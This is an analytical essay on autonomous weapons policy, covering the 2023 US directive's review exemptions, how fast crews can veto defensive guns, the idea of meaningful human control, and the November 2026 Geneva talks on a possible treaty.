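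A weapon must also complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. This is the rule that most directly addresses a system left on its own, but if the communication link is down, the weapon can only stop, which may leave a ship or base undefended. The department accepts that trade-off to some extent. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. The definition gives no figure for an acceptable level.

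#### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. Neither do operator-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target only equipment, not people. The exempt weapons still have to meet the testing and design rules.

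A sentry gun would need the review if it selected people by itself, but not if a soldier made each choice. If the US military bought the SGR-A1, how closely officials examined it would therefore depend on how the dispute over its automatic mode was resolved. The U.S. Department of Defense's earlier edition of the directive, from 2012, expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption. The word "materiel" has much the same effect for a person on foot, but it presumably includes a boat or an aircraft with people inside.

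The 2023 edition also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, even when the attack is not time-critical. If the gun on an uncrewed patrol boat mistakes an approaching fishing boat for an attacker, it may kill several people to protect a vessel with nobody on board. The crew of a warship can at least argue that waiting for approval might get them killed.

#### Supervision with seconds to spare

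Under the directive, a weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not specify how often operators must succeed.

Suppose a gun's radar picks up a missile 6 kilometres away and the gun opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the 4.5 kilometres in 15 seconds, and one flying at 700 metres a second covers them in 6.4 seconds. The table shows how many vetoes would arrive before the first shot for an operator with a median time of 18 seconds and for an alert crew with a median of 6 seconds. It uses the same assumptions as the 20-second veto.

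| Speed of the target | Time to veto | Vetoes in time, median 18 seconds | Vetoes in time, median 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 15 seconds | 36% | 97% |
| 700 metres a second | 6.4 seconds | 2% | 55% |

These figures cover only errors the crew recognises. For such errors, a well-drilled crew can supervise the gun effectively when the target is slow, but when it is fast, supervision mostly begins after the gun has started firing. The crew may still prevent a second burst, which is useful if the target is a cloud of metal strips but too late if the first burst has killed a pilot.

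Defenders of the exemption can reply that the human decision came earlier, when the captain judged that an attack was likely and switched the gun to automatic. The sailors would also be the first to die if the gun failed to fire, and no other crew could react faster. These points justify having the gun, but they don't justify calling it supervised when nobody can stop it in time. The Pentagon could keep the exemption and require each programme to test how many staged errors a crew stops before the first shot. If the crew stopped very few, the weapon would have to meet the requirements for weapons that operate without supervision.

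#### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so parts of the 2023 text may be out of date.

Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum directs the military to adopt AI faster but also to respect the chain of command. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy tricks a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians. The concern is reasonable, since the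 directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that an update to the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, not the future systems in the doctrine. Even for the present, the statement can be true only because it is limited to AI, since Phalanx selects and fires at targets using rules that engineers wrote decades ago.

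### What makes control meaningful

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Campaigners wanted a standard that an army could not meet just by seating someone in front of a button. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely, building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own.

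Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a ship's crew would hold fire on seeing that an object was an airliner, the gun should hold fire when the object is an airliner. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible.

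The spring gun meets the second condition but not the first. Its owner knew what it would do, and a court made him pay damages, but the gun could not respond to its victim's reason for being there, which was to fetch a bird. The Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado in 2003 fell short on both conditions, since its software could not respond to the aircraft being friendly and its crew did not understand when the software failed.

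Neither condition requires a stop button or a minimum time to intervene. A Phalanx that nobody can interrupt could still satisfy both on the open sea, with no friendly aircraft nearby and a captain who knows its weaknesses. Both could go unmet when a sentry gun's operator approves every alert after a glance at a label. The tracking condition also covers missed threats, because a gun that fails to engage a real missile is not responding to the crew's reasons. This makes the account more useful for security systems than a rule that only requires approval.

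Critics object that the idea is hard to turn into law. Liu and Xu report that it has no agreed definition, that scholars doubt it is precise enough for legislation, and that the United States finds it subjective. The tracking condition also leaves unclear whose reasons count. A missile crew wants to survive, an airline passenger wants the crew to wait, and a commander may have reasons that no weapon should follow. Supporters can answer that law already relies on words like "reasonable" and "proportionate", which courts and armies define more exactly through cases. But the meanings of those words developed through many public disputes, and armies usually keep the details of mistaken engagements secret.

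### Control set in advance

People can control a weapon that acts too fast for them by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. As early as 1907, a treaty banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

Limiting how long a weapon stays in automatic mode can greatly reduce mistaken firings. Suppose friendly aircraft come close to a ship six times a day, and its gun would misidentify one in 200 of them as a missile. If the gun is always in automatic mode, it will fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 33 days. If the crew uses that mode for only 20 minutes a day, when they expect an attack, it will do so about once every six and a half years. The real improvement would be smaller, because a ship's own aircraft are more likely to be in the air during an attack, as they were when the USS Gettysburg fired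 on two of them. The limit also leaves the ship without automatic protection for the rest of the day, so if an attack comes without warning, the gun will probably be on standby, as it was on the USS Stark.

Limiting where a weapon can fire involves a similar choice. During an exercise in 1989, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, fired again at the falling wreckage and hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. Preventing the Phalanx from firing toward the other ship would have saved him, but it would also have prevented it from firing at a real missile coming from that direction.

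The essay in War on the Rocks makes the strongest case for this kind of control. It argues that talk of a "loop" suggests a constant human oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have, and that the judgement that matters is the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. Gunners cannot call back an artillery shell, but nobody concludes that it is out of control, because the gunners chose where it would land. A force that expects to lose communications in a war also cannot count on asking for approval later.

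The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argued in a statement reported by WFTV that a bullet follows a predictable path, whereas an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable. Its user may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The longer the weapon searches and the larger the area, the less its user can know in advance about what it will encounter. A school bus may enter the area, or the soldiers it was meant to attack may surrender. The laws of war require attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and a judgement made in the morning may no longer hold by noon. This objection applies to a drone that searches for vehicles all day near a town, but mostly not to a ship's gun that is on for 20 minutes over empty water.

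Limits also depend on the people who set them. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, apparently the propane tanks. If this is right, people had already limited the drone to the wrong place, and a rule requiring human control would not have protected anyone there. The existing ban on attacking civilians should have protected them. The investigation also shows that wreckage can sometimes reveal what the software did and what its operators did.

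### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their review conference, held every five years, began on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

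In September, a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, including the basis of a definition, but left open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes a text that could support a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for others, and calls for a one-year mandate to negotiate it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

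The conference instead gave the experts two more years. They are to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and recommend its legal form in 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the text uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The wording matters because "negotiate" implies a treaty, while "develop" also leaves room for a set of guidelines. A binding protocol remains possible, but the same countries will be able to block it in 2028.

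Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down" and counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, puts the number above 100 and includes Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. It also says that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules.

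#### What each side would allow

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The table compares how this proposal and the 2023 US directive apply to four weapons.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles, with a crew able to stop it | No senior review | Legal, within limits |
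| Sentry gun that fires only at a person a soldier has selected | No senior review | Outside the proposal |
| Sentry gun that selects people by itself | Senior review | Banned |
| Drone that searches a wide area for tanks | Senior review | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable |

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law restricts what an army may attack but does not specify how much control it must keep over its weapons, so each army can decide for itself. They also think the best time to ban a weapon is before armies come to depend on it. In 1995, states adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and the United States and Russia later joined it. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. A treaty could reduce the number of these weapons that factories make and governments lose, although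 it would not stop a criminal from building one.

American governments have argued for years that the laws of war already apply to every weapon and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. An autonomous weapon might call off an attack when it detects a bus, which a shell cannot do. Requiring a person to approve every shot would also have left ships without an effective last defence against missiles. This is a decisive objection to such a rule but a weak one to the Red Cross proposal, which would allow such defences.

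Verification is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that needs human approval for each strike attack without it. A country that kept its word could then lose to one that cheated. Armies have mostly respected the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors either, but autonomous drones might decide a battle, which blinding lasers were never expected to do.

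Russia has argued in earlier rounds of talks that the laws of war are sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Its best argument is that weapons differ so much that one standard may suit none of them. A mine, a ship's gun and a drone do need different limits, but a treaty could set limits for each. Leaving the choice entirely to states would let the least careful armies set the weakest limits for themselves. Russia also has an interest in delaying a treaty while it uses such drones in Ukraine.

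#### A route around the veto

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments took a similar route outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several European countries close to Russia have left it since 2025 because they fear an invasion. The ban still helped cut the production and trade of mines for more than two decades. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might restrain many smaller armies and most exporters but do little to restrain the countries with the most advanced systems.

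Rules made in Geneva would probably cover only armed conflict. Border police who put an automatic gun on a fence in peacetime would be bound by human rights law, which generally allows police to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line could hardly meet that test, however accurately it detects people.
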